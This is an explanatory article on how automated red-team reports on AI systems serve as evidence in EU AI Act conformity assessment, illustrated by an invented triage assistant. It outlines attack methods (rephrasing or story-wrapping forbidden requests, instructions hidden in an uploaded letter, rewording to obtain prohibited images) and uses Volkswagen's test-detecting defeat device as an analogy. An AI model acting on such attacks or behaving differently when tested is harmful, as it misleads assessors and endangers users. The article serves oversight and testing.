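# Automated red-team reports as evidence in AI conformity assessment

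## What an automated red-team report contains and who receives it

An automated red-team report records a test in which software attacked an AI system and counted how often the system misbehaved. Engineers have used such reports mainly to find and fix weaknesses. Some testing tools now also produce a version for compliance staff, which could easily reach the people who decide whether a product complies with the law. That decision is part of conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a product meets specified requirements, usually before it goes on sale.

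Red teaming and conformity assessment developed separately. Red teaming comes from military exercises and computer security, where a friendly team plays the enemy and tells the defenders what it broke. Conformity assessment comes from product safety law and has its own institutions and fairly settled rules about who may vouch for what. The red-team report an assessor reads was often written for someone else.

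### How software attacks an AI system

Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, defines red teaming as a type of evaluation that looks for vulnerabilities in generative AI models. In practice, testers prompt a model to see whether it produces harmful content. For a finished product, the target system includes the model, its instructions, its filters, the tools it can call and its settings, and an attack can exploit a weakness in any of them. Each attack has an attack goal, the specific misbehaviour it is meant to produce, such as disclosing a patient's record.

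Ofcom divides an exercise into four stages: planning, attacking, analysing the results and acting on them. Automated red teaming gives the attacking and most of the analysing to software. An attacker model, itself an AI model, writes and adapts the attacks. A judge decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge can be a person, a simple rule (a search for certain words in the response, say) or another AI model. A typical run goes like this:

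1. Someone chooses the attack goals, from a published list or from the hazards of the particular product.
2. The attacker model receives a goal, with instructions on how to pursue it, and writes an attack. It may rephrase a forbidden request, translate it or wrap it in a story.
3. The tool sends the attack to the target system and stores the response, along with any action the system took, such as looking something up in a database.
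4. The judge compares the response with the attack goal and records success or failure, often with a score for severity.
5. The attacker model uses that verdict to write a better attack, or the tool moves on to another goal.
6. When the budget of attempts runs out, the tool counts the successes and fills in the report.

*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that also adapts its choice of what to test. For each risk category, the system counts the tests run so far, n, and the failures, f. It then draws a random number for each category from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, as a plausible guess at the failure rate, and tests the category with the highest draw. Draws for categories with few tests vary widely, so those categories still get tested, while categories with high failure rates tend to get high draws and therefore more tests. This is a sensible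 way to find faults, but it makes the overall failure rate depend partly on how the system chose its tests. Zhang and colleagues warn that their rates do not estimate how often failures happen in real use.

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same prompts, which makes scores easier to compare. Zhang and colleagues tried both approaches on one target, the language model Kimi K2.6. When they replayed fixed prompts, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 5.5%, depending on which of seven AI models served as judge. With adaptive attacks, it ranged from 8.1% to 77%, depending on which models wrote and judged the attacks. A reader can therefore conclude very little from an adaptive test's failure rate without knowing which models served as attacker and judge.

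Human red teams are slower than software. Ofcom cites an Anthropic exercise that took eight months to collect nearly 40,000 attacks from 324 crowdworkers, whereas software can run thousands in an afternoon. But people can follow up on something nobody planned for and apply knowledge of the field. For example, a triage nurse is likely to recognise a polite, fluent answer that would leave a patient in danger, while an AI judge may miss it.

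Automated red-teaming still depends on human judgement, because people write the instructions that the attacker model follows. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) varied only these instructions across 22,500 attacks on five models, keeping the attacker model and attack method fixed. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples of the target behaviour and 14.4% of the time when they did not, though other features of the templates containing the examples may explain part of the gap. Readers cannot see the judgement that went into the instructions unless the report reproduces them.

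The final figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or attack goals that the judge counts as successful. The report must state which of the two it uses. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) defines the rate over individual attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) finds that published rates usually count goals, and that some studies count a goal as achieved if any one of several hundred attempts worked. The same run can therefore be correctly reported with two quite different percentages.

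### Who does what in conformity assessment

In iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC arranges conformity assessment in levels. The product and the requirements it has to meet are at the top, the bodies that assess products are below it, and the accreditation bodies that assess those bodies are at the base. The rules for carrying out an assessment bind the assessor, not the manufacturer. Six parties may deal with a red-team report.

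| Party | Its job | Its dealings with a red-team report |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Develops the AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name | Runs or commissions the test and submits the report |
| Testing laboratory | Measures something about the product by a stated method and reports the result | Runs the attacks or repeats them; it may belong to the provider or be independent |
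| Certifier | Reviews evidence against a set of requirements and decides whether to issue a certificate | Weighs the report with the other evidence |
| Notified body | Carries out the assessments that EU law reserves for third parties, once a member state has designated it | Accepts the report, asks for more tests or runs its own |
| Accreditation body | Checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent and impartial for a stated kind of work | Does not rule on the product; may examine how a laboratory runs such tests |
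| Market surveillance authority | Checks products already on sale and can order a provider to correct or withdraw them | May demand the report later, for instance after an incident |

Testing produces a result, and certification is a separate decision that the product meets a requirement, even where one organisation does both. A laboratory can accurately report that 12 of 1,000 attacks succeeded without judging whether 12 is too many. The certifier must make that judgement, and needs a requirement to compare the number with. Automated reports tend to blur this distinction because the software can print a word like "safe" or "critical" next to the measurement. That word may help an engineer decide what to fix first, but it is not a certification decision because no certifier made it.

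A red-team report on medical software usually goes to a notified body. Most devices that are or contain software fall into class IIa or higher under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, according to iTeh Standards, and their manufacturers need a notified body for the conformity assessment. Under the earlier medical device directives, these bodies expected software makers to submit their whole quality system for assessment, reasoning that nobody can test software exhaustively. That gives them a reason not to be persuaded by a large number of tests, and the reason seems stronger for language models, since a user can type anything.

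### What the report contains and what it often leaves out

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) give a vendor's account of a full report in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. Their company, Dreadnode, sells a tool that turns each run into a set of findings. Each finding has a severity level, a score from 0 to 1 for how completely the target system complied, the attack that worked best, the response to it, the attack method, and a link to the whole conversation. Charts break down the success rate by method and by type of harm. For executives and compliance readers, the tool exports a PDF with a summary, the severity breakdown, the top findings and compliance tags. A human reviewer can overrule the judge on any finding, and the totals then update.

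Much of this is useful to an assessor, especially the stored conversations, which let someone else check the judge's decisions. The compliance tags call for more caution. The tool assigns them automatically based on the types of attack and harm, and they refer to security catalogues and voluntary frameworks such as the OWASP list of risks for language-model applications. A tag records what kind of attack took place, so it does not show whether the product meets any legal requirement.

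Headline figures need the same care. Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85% in their case study. Their results list 674 attacks, of which 401 (59.5%) fully achieved the goal, 20 partly achieved it and 253 were refused. The 85% matches the number of findings (573) divided by the number of attacks, and 152 of those findings are low severity. Full and partial successes total 421, exactly 152 fewer than the number of findings, so the 85% appears to include 152 refusals counted as successes. This makes the target look worse, but a loose definition of success in a provider's report could just as easily make it look better.

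Dheekonda and colleagues publish enough detail for readers to redo the calculation, but many reports do not. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define the success rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from the code they release, and that this usually can't be fixed afterwards unless the testers logged every attempt in detail. Studies also rarely give the judge's error rate on the specific system tested.

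Reports also often omit the instructions given to the attacker. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found some reports that mention red teaming without describing the instructions at all. They call a success rate without its instructions "uninterpretable". Some testers withhold the instructions because the text could help a real attacker. That is a reasonable argument against publishing them, but a much weaker one against showing them to a notified body, which has a duty of confidentiality.

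Reports may also omit a comparison with what people could do without the AI system. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team reports for this, because harmful text that anyone can find with a web search adds little to the danger. The criticism applies to attack goals that seek dangerous information, but much less to a leaked patient record, which no web search would have supplied.

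These gaps persist partly because no agreed template exists. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no unified protocol for reporting results, and warned that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process" in which a company states that it tested and gives no details. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) also criticizes unclear reporting and contrasts it with computer security, where reporting practices are strong. Individual companies set their own rules. For example, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes instructing each human tester to document findings, usually in a set format. International standards are still being developed. ISS's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a project page from the Serbian standards institute, outlines guidance on planning and carrying out red teaming. ISO's *Artificial intelligence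 — Testing of AI — Part 8* lists a draft companion document that will cover the analysis of results and best practice for documentation.

### An invented example: the triage assistant

Suppose a provider sells a triage assistant as medical software. This example and all its figures are invented. The assistant uses a language model to read a patient's description of symptoms and suggest how urgently the patient needs care. The provider applies to a notified body and includes in its file an automated red-team report that a commercial tool generated seven months earlier.

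The test made five attempts at each of 200 attack goals, 1,000 in all. An AI judge counted 12 successes, and the summary on the first page gives the result as "98.8% safe".

The arithmetic is correct, since 12 successes in 1,000 attempts is 1.2%, which leaves 98.8%, but these are percentages of attempts, not goals. With five attempts at each of the 200 goals, the 12 successes must belong to between 3 and 12 goals, so the attacker model achieved between 1.5% and 6% of its goals at least once. Neither the rate per attempt nor the rate per goal covers harms missing from the list of goals. If none of the goals involved persuading the assistant to play down an emergency, the report contains no evidence on that point, however many attempts it records. More generally, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that a red team's failure to find a risk does not imply that the risk is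 low.

The word "safe" also describes the assistant alone, but the result of 12 depends on the whole test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that an observed harm rate depends jointly on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the sampling and the threat model (the assumptions about who attacks and how). A weaker attacker model or a more lenient judge would have produced a better score for the same assistant.

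From the first page, the assessor can tell that seven months ago one tool made 1,000 attack attempts on some version of the assistant, and that one AI judge counted 12 of them as successes. The provider wants the notified body to conclude that the assistant now on offer meets its legal requirements. The assessor has to decide how far the report supports that conclusion.

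## Match the report to a legal requirement and a claim

No single test can support the claim that "the assistant meets its legal requirements". The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets seven groups of requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk, in Articles 9 to 15: risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity. Red-teaming produces evidence about a system's risks, robustness and security, but very little about the rest. A provider who submits a red-team report should therefore name the requirement it supports and state a claim that someone else could check.

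### What the AI Act asks of a test

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the product's life. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. As part of this process, it must test the system before sale at the latest, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set beforehand to suit the system's purpose.

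A provider who picks the threshold after seeing the results can always pick one that the product passes. In the invented triage assistant's test, attacks succeeded in 12 of 1,000 attempts. If the provider's risk file, dated before the test, allowed success in 2% of attempts, the assistant passed. If the file instead allowed success on 1% of goals, the assistant failed, because the attacks achieved at least 1.5% of them. If there was no threshold, the report may help the engineers, but it doesn't show the kind of testing that Article 9 requires. An assessor would do well to ask for the dated risk file before looking at the results, and to check that it sets separate limits for separate harms, because a rate that is tolerable for clumsy wording is unlikely to be tolerable for leaked records.

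Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means coping with errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people interact with the system. Cybersecurity means resisting unauthorised third parties who exploit a vulnerability to change how the system behaves. The attacks that the article lists for providers to guard against, where appropriate, include poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause a mistake, and attacks on confidentiality.

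Red-teaming tools tend to mix these up because a tool needs only a goal and a verdict, and the assessor then has to sort them again. For example, a patient who exaggerates symptoms to be seen sooner is an authorised user of the assistant, so that goal fits foreseeable misuse under Article 9 better than it fits cybersecurity. The table sorts four goals that the invented test might include.

| Attack goal (invented) | Requirement it bears on | What the assessor still has to settle |
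|---|---|---|
| The assistant discloses another patient's record | Article 15, cybersecurity | Whether the test set-up held any records to disclose |
| Instructions hidden in an uploaded letter change the urgency rating | Article 15, cybersecurity | Whether the product on sale accepts uploads |
| A user talks the assistant into a higher urgency than the symptoms justify | Article 9, foreseeable misuse | How much other patients would suffer from the delay |
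| The assistant uses offensive language | None directly | Whether the provider's risk file treats this as a risk to health or rights |

The report also needs the right form. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, lists what the technical documentation must contain. Point 2(g) requires the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". A PDF that a tool exports automatically is dated, but no responsible person has signed it. Someone at the provider has to sign it and, by signing, also vouches for the AI judge's verdicts.

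The word "all" also matters because a provider who can generate one report in an afternoon can generate ten. If the provider files only the best one, it leaves out nine that the annex appears to require. Under point 4, the provider must explain why its metrics suit the system, which is the natural place to defend a choice between a rate per attempt and a rate per goal.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and lets smaller companies supply the documentation on a simplified form. Notified bodies must accept the form, but they can still find the evidence on it insufficient.

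### What a notified body can demand

*Annex VII* (also in the European Commission's online text) gives a notified body three powers if it doubts a report, each allowing it to examine the system more deeply than the last.

Point 4.3 of Annex VII gives the notified body full access to the training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant and as far as its task requires. It's debatable whether stored attack conversations count as a testing data set, since the attacker model writes many of them during the run. This probably matters little in practice, because Annex IV already requires the logs.

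Point 4.4 will matter most for red-team reports. It lets the notified body require further evidence or tests from the provider. In the invented example, the body could ask the provider to add goals about playing down an emergency and to have a second judge score the stored responses. If the provider's tests still don't satisfy the notified body, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". This is a duty, so a body that distrusts a report shouldn't just note its doubts and certify anyway. But "as appropriate" gives the body some discretion over whether to test, and bodies without red-teaming staff may be tempted to use it to avoid testing.

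Point 4.5 lets the notified body access the model itself, including its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The notified body must first exhaust all other reasonable means of verifying conformity, then make a reasoned request. Access is still subject to the law on trade secrets and intellectual property.

Providers of language-model products often have no parameters to show. A company that builds a triage assistant on another firm's model can hand over only what that firm allows. Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs in order to comply. In July the European Union extended this rule to name suppliers of AI models expressly, and made breaches subject to fines. The rule is meant to help the provider comply, and it isn't clear that it also requires a supplier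 to open its model to the provider's notified body. The assessor should ask for the written agreement early, before anyone needs to rely on it.

### Which route a product takes

Many red-team reports will never reach a notified body. Article 43 of the Act sets out who assesses which system. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) map its routes product by product in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. They work at the German accreditation body but write in their own name. The table combines their map with the July amendments.

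| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | When the high-risk rules start |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement | The provider, by internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; generally a notified body otherwise | 2 December 2027 |
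| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law names, with parts of Annex VII added | 2 August 2028 |
| Products under the laws in Annex I, Section B, such as vehicles and now machinery | Outside Article 43; the product's own law has to take up the AI requirements | Depends on that law; for machinery, by 2 August 2028 |

For a recruitment tool, the red-team report goes into the provider's file, and no outsider has to read it before the tool goes on sale. The provider must keep the file for ten years, so the first outsider to scrutinize the report may be a market surveillance authority investigating a complaint.

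Jacobs and colleagues criticise how the Act classifies AI in regulated products. Under this route, an AI system is high-risk only if the product's own law already requires a third-party assessment, regardless of any danger the AI might add. They give the example of custom-made medical software that informs decisions with potentially fatal consequences. Medical-device law mostly exempts custom-made devices from third-party assessment, so the AI Act doesn't class such software as high-risk under this route. Someone who receives a red-team report on the software may find no Article 9 threshold or Article 15 requirement to compare the report with, and has to look for one in medical-device law.

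Another of their criticisms is now weaker. They found that many product procedures, unlike Annex VII, do not require an audit of the provider's quality management system, meaning its internal rules for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The European Union has since rewritten Article 43(3), which now requires an assessment of that system under the product route, followed by periodic audits. This should help with automated reports in particular, because an auditor can ask how many runs the provider made, who chose the attack goals and what happened to the unfavourable results, none of which a single report would show.

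### The triage assistant after the July amendments

The invented triage assistant remains on the medical-device route because the European Union left medical devices in Section A when it moved machinery to Section B. The provider follows the procedure in the Medical Device Regulation, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of that procedure, using the Annex VII powers described above. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, also believes that the format of the assessment stays the same.

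Annex III lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as a high-risk use, so an assistant that ranks emergency patients could be high-risk both as a medical device and as a listed use. Under the amended Article 43(3), a system in both categories follows the procedure for the product, which here is the medical-device procedure. But the amended provision on dates gives December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for regulated products, with no rule for a system that is both. A cautious provider would plan for December 2027.

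Neither date has arrived. A notified body that decides on the application in December 2026 will apply the Medical Device Regulation, which has its own requirements on software validation and IT security. If the provider cites Article 15 of the AI Act in its file today, it shows that it has prepared for a rule that doesn't yet bind it.

The rule may not apply to this version of the assistant for years. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives providers a reason to sell early. The exemption may not last long for a language-model product, since providers replace the underlying model fairly often and that could count as a significant design change.

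Parts of Articles 9 to 15 could also stop applying where medical-device law, or another law in Section A, already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must adopt rules specifying those cases by 2 August 2027. Article 9 looks easier to set aside, because medical-device makers already have to manage risks. Medical-device law has no such close equivalent to Article 15's provisions on attacks against AI. An assessor who reads a report in 2028 will have to check that the article it cites still applies to medical devices.

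Under the amendments, a system that meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The triage provider can't use this route, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices.

Finally, the July Regulation makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for third-party conformity assessment of two groups of high-risk systems before they are sold. Notified bodies will carry out the assessments on its behalf. The first group is systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It excludes products covered by Annex I, so a model developer that sold its own triage device would still go to a notified body as usual. The second group is systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and it has no exception for medical devices. If a search engine of that size built in the triage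 assistant, the application would appear to go to the Commission.

### Standards and notified bodies in December 2026

Harmonised standards are supposed to specify what Articles 9 and 15 leave open, such as how to test resistance to attack and how much is enough. A provider who follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities initially assume that the product complies with the requirements the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had completed one standard and were still developing the rest.

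That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the Act, written for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, it took effect for legal purposes on 14 October 2026, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. A provider can use it to show that it has an orderly process for testing, but not that 12 successes in 1,000 is an acceptable result.

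Outsiders have trouble seeing what the remaining standards will require. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked on 27 November to make the development of these standards more transparent.

The international guidance on red teaming is no further along. ISS lists it as a project registered in April 2025, with no published text. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), an overview from the same series, gives assessors a common vocabulary for test documents. Both are technical specifications, which are lighter than full standards. Even after the red-teaming specification is published, following it will bring no presumption of conformity in the EU unless the European standards bodies turn it into a harmonised standard and the Commission cites it.

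For now, each provider sets its own pass mark. Annex IV requires a provider without harmonised standards to describe in detail how it met each requirement, and the assessor has to judge the pass mark as well as the result. The lack of harmonised standards also rules out some of the routes in Article 43. If the high-risk rules applied today, a biometrics provider could not qualify for internal control by applying harmonised standards, because none covers Articles 9 to 15.

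Notified bodies, which do the judging, are also in short supply. *Article 28*, in the European Commission's online text, requires each member state to name at least one authority that designates and monitors them. Before the July amendments were final, the association Team-NB warned that designations under the AI Act might not begin until early 2027. That would leave well under two years to designate the bodies and assess every affected device, and Team-NB predicted bottlenecks.

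To ease the time pressure, the European Union temporarily lets a body that already assesses products under a Section A law assess their AI too, provided that its existing designation included checks on its independence and competence. The body must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, describe this as a power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, the power ends about six months before the rules for medical devices start to apply, and a body still waiting for its designation that spring could not assess AI in the meantime. The article itself sets only the deadline for applying, so it could be read as letting the power last longer.

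The Regulation also introduced codes that define what each body may assess. For the triage assistant, the relevant ones appear to be AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0301, for generative AI and systems built on general-purpose models. Emerging technologies, including agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), have a separate code. It helps to check a body's codes before applying, since a body with long experience of medical software may not be designated to assess language models.

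### The separate duty to test general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, but it applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so it may not be the right article to cite in a conformity file. These are roughly the most capable models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. Their developers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial tests, and reduce the systemic risks they find. The duty took effect in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

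The Commission supervises the developers directly, and most of the practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice. None of this is conformity assessment, because no notified body examines the model and nobody issues a certificate. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission hasn't yet requested harmonised standards for these models, and following the code brings no presumption of conformity.

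Suppose the triage provider adds its model supplier's Article 55 report to the file. The supplier tested the bare model, without the assistant's instructions, filters or patient database, and probably looked for help with weapons or cyberattacks. A good result is therefore almost no evidence of whether the assistant would leak a patient record or underestimate the urgency of chest pain. A bad result is more useful because it can reveal a weakness that the provider should test for. If the supplier found that its model fails in long, persistent conversations, the provider's own tests should cover them, and an assessor can ask why if they don't.

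### What a success proves and what a clean run proves

One verified successful attack proves that a system can fail. If the triage assistant discloses another patient's test record, and a person reads the conversation and confirms that the judge classified it correctly, that failure stands regardless of how many times the assistant refused elsewhere.

A run without successes supports a much weaker conclusion: this particular test found no failure that its judge recognised.

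One example is enough to show that the assistant can fail, but showing that it can't be made to fail would require ruling out failure on every message a patient might type. If one message in 100,000 triggers a weakness, a tool that tries 1,000 messages at random will miss it about 99% of the time. Real tools search more effectively than that, but a report seldom shows how much more effectively.

A clean run can still be useful evidence, depending on the probability, d, that the tool would find a serious weakness if there was one. If an assessor initially thinks such a weakness is as likely as not, the odds are 1 to 1. A clean run lowers them to (1 − d) to 1, assuming the tool never raises a false alarm. The probability of a weakness therefore drops from 50% to about 9% if d is 0.9, but only to about 47% if d is 0.1. The assessor needs to know d, but reports usually give the number of attempts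 instead.

The law complicates both halves of this. A proven failure is not automatically a breach, because Article 15 asks for an "appropriate" level of security and Article 9 works with probabilities, so both leave room for some failures. The 12 successes in the invented report may be compatible with the Act, depending on what they were. And a provider seldom has to prove that failure is impossible. It can make a narrower claim, for instance:

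> In version 3.1, attackers with an ordinary patient account obtained another patient's record on no more than 1% of attack goals, the limit set in the risk file before the test.

The version number and limit are invented, like the rest of the example. An automated test could support or refute such a claim, and the assessor can check each part of it. "98.8% safe" can't be checked in the same way because it specifies no harm, attacker or limit.

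### When a finding counts against the provider

Under the July amendments, a red-team finding could also help to show that selling a product is illegal. Since 2 December 2026, the prohibited practices in Article 5 of the Act have included AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose. It also covers other systems if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that can be obtained without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

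A red-team report can supply evidence on most of these points. In another invented example, a tester using an ordinary account on a photo-editing app gets prohibited output in 40 of 50 attempts by rewording requests in ways that users already discuss in public. The 40 successes suggest that the outcome is reproducible, the public discussion makes it foreseeable, and the ordinary account shows that nobody had to modify the system. The provider would be left to argue that its safeguards were reasonable. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material, which would be hard to show after 40 successes in 50 attempts.

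In other cases, one success would prove much less, because the conditions of the test matter as much as the result. If a single attempt in several thousand succeeded and nobody could repeat it, the provider could fairly reply that the outcome isn't reproducible. If the tester first had to retrain the model to remove its refusals, that looks like significant technical modification.

Testers also face some legal risk, because a successful attack may produce material that is illegal to create. For child sexual abuse material, the recitals mention red teaming to check compliance with the ban as a legitimate use, but only where national law provides a defence. A laboratory would need to establish whether it has that defence before running any attacks.

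Ignorance is a weak defence under this wording, because the standard is what was reasonably foreseeable, which doesn't depend on what the provider chose to find out. Providers may still decide that it's safer not to test, since they would then have no incriminating report, and fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for larger companies. But a provider without test results will struggle to demonstrate that its safeguards work. A provider that tested, found the problem and released the product unchanged is probably in a more dangerous position. The ban also expects providers to correct misuse that they observe or that others report, and a dated, signed report makes it difficult to deny having known.

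## Confirm that the tested system is the one to be certified

A claim about version 3.1 of a product needs a test of version 3.1. A language-model product consists of parts that different companies can change at different times, often without changing the product's name. An assessor should therefore find out exactly what the red-team tool attacked before reviewing the results.

### What fixes a system's identity

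The AI Act already requires the provider to document most of the necessary details about the product. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), reproduces the list from Annex IV in its guide to technical documentation. The provider must give the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, and every form in which it supplies the system, such as a download or an API (an interface through which other software sends requests). It must also describe any pre-trained systems from third parties and how it modified them. The assessor needs the same details about the system that the automated red-team tool attacked, and can then compare the two lists.

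| Part | What to record | How a change can void the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A dated version, or a hash of the parameters | A new model may comply with requests that the old one refused |
| System instructions | The full text | Deleting one sentence can remove the only thing that stopped an attack |
| Filters | Versions and thresholds | A looser filter may let through attacks that it blocked in the test |
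| Connected tools | Each tool and its permissions | An assistant that couldn't open patient records in the test had none to leak |
| Retrieval data | A dated copy of the documents that the system searches | New documents may hold confidential material or hidden instructions |
| Sampling settings | The temperature and other controls on randomness | A test with little randomness can miss a response that the product gives one time in 50 |
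| Access route | The app or API, and the type of account | The API may skip a filter that the app applies |

A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the hash, so two people can confirm that they hold the same model by comparing hashes, without sending each other the model. But matching hashes confirm only the item in the first row of the table.

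Improvements to a system can also invalidate a test result. Suppose a provider tightens a filter so that its triage product no longer discusses drug overdoses. Attackers will get less out of the product, but it will also be less help to a patient who has just overdosed.

### Models that another company hosts

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can compute the hash itself. One that rents a model sends each request to the supplier and never sees the parameters, so it knows only which model name it requested. Suppliers often offer dated versions, which they keep available for a limited time, and a general name that points to the newest version. If a product uses the general name, its model can change without the provider releasing anything. A dated version is safer, but the supplier may still change its filters or the software that runs the model.

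Requests sent to a single model name can also reach two different models. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes how companies test updates by sending randomly selected users to the new version. Suppose attacks succeed 1.2% of the time on the current model and 12% on the updated one (both figures invented). If a tenth of the red-team tool's requests reach the updated model, the report will show a success rate of about 2.3%, which is wrong for both models.

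The contract between provider and supplier can prevent some unnoticed changes to the model by naming a dated version and setting a notice period for changes. The red-team tool can store the version identifier that the supplier returns with each response, if it returns one. The provider can also send the same few hundred prompts every day and investigate when the pattern of answers shifts. None of these measures proves that the model stayed the same, but together they make an unnoticed change much less likely.

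### The Grenfell fire tests

On 14 June 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), part of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's Phase 2 report, examines how manufacturers had tested the building's insulation and cladding. For both products, customers received evidence that didn't describe what they were buying.

Celotex wanted to sell its foam insulation for buildings more than 18 metres high. One way to comply with the rules was to pass a large fire test of a complete wall, not just the insulation. In February 2014 the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a testing organisation, burned a mock wall with Celotex's insulation behind 8mm cladding panels. The wall failed, and BRE stopped the test after 26 minutes, when flames rose over the top.

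For a second test in May, Celotex switched to 12mm panels and added 6mm boards of magnesium oxide, which doesn't burn. It placed the boards at the top of the wall and beside the temperature sensors that would help decide the result, then covered them with thinner panels to keep the surface even. This wall passed, but BRE's report left the magnesium oxide boards out of its list of components.

Celotex then launched the insulation as RS5000 and advertised it as tested and therefore acceptable above 18 metres. It gave customers a shortened report without photographs or diagrams, and one copy went to Harley, the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower. The sales literature warned that the classification applied only "to the system as tested and detailed in the classification report". But the report's list of components was false, so a customer who followed that advice would have compared the planned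 wall with a system other than the one tested.

BRE's procedures required staff to compare the wall with the drawings, which Celotex had not updated since the failed test. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, that comparison, or even one with the materials delivered, would have made the discrepancy obvious. A photograph in the full report showed the white boards, but two internal reviewers missed them. The Inquiry concluded that the BRE technician in charge knew about the boards and deliberately omitted them.

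Arconic made the cladding panels, which were the main reason the fire spread so fast. It sold a panel called Reynobond 55 PE but relied partly on a 1997 test of Reynobond 160 PE, which had a different plastic core and different coatings. The laboratory said that its results applied only to the specimens it tested. In July 2006 Arconic's UK sales representative reminded senior colleagues that the company had given customers certificates for other products to see whether that would keep them happy.

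Even a test of the right panel could give the wrong result, depending on how builders fixed the panel to the wall. They could rivet it flat or have it folded into "cassettes" that hang on rails. Arconic commissioned tests of both forms in December 2004, and the cassettes, which were the form used on Grenfell Tower, did far worse.

AI providers could make each of these mistakes without meaning to deceive anyone. A report on last year's model resembles the 1997 test, and a report on the right model with the wrong tools or filters resembles the riveted panel. Celotex's case is the hardest for an assessor, because the report itself misdescribed the wall. The best protection is to check the description against records that the report's author didn't write, such as the supplier's version identifiers and the provider's release log. BRE's delivery notes could have served the same purpose.

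### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's diesel cars were physically the same in the laboratory and on the road, but their software behaved differently in each. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that the software could detect an official emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory, a car's driven wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel hardly moves, and the speed follows a published schedule. When the readings matched that pattern, the software ran the emission controls fully. Otherwise it cut them back, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to between 10 and 40 times the permitted level. Lawyers call such software a defeat device. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide were affected.

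Researchers at West Virginia University had found the gap by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board. In their 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, two Volkswagens met the US emissions limit in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

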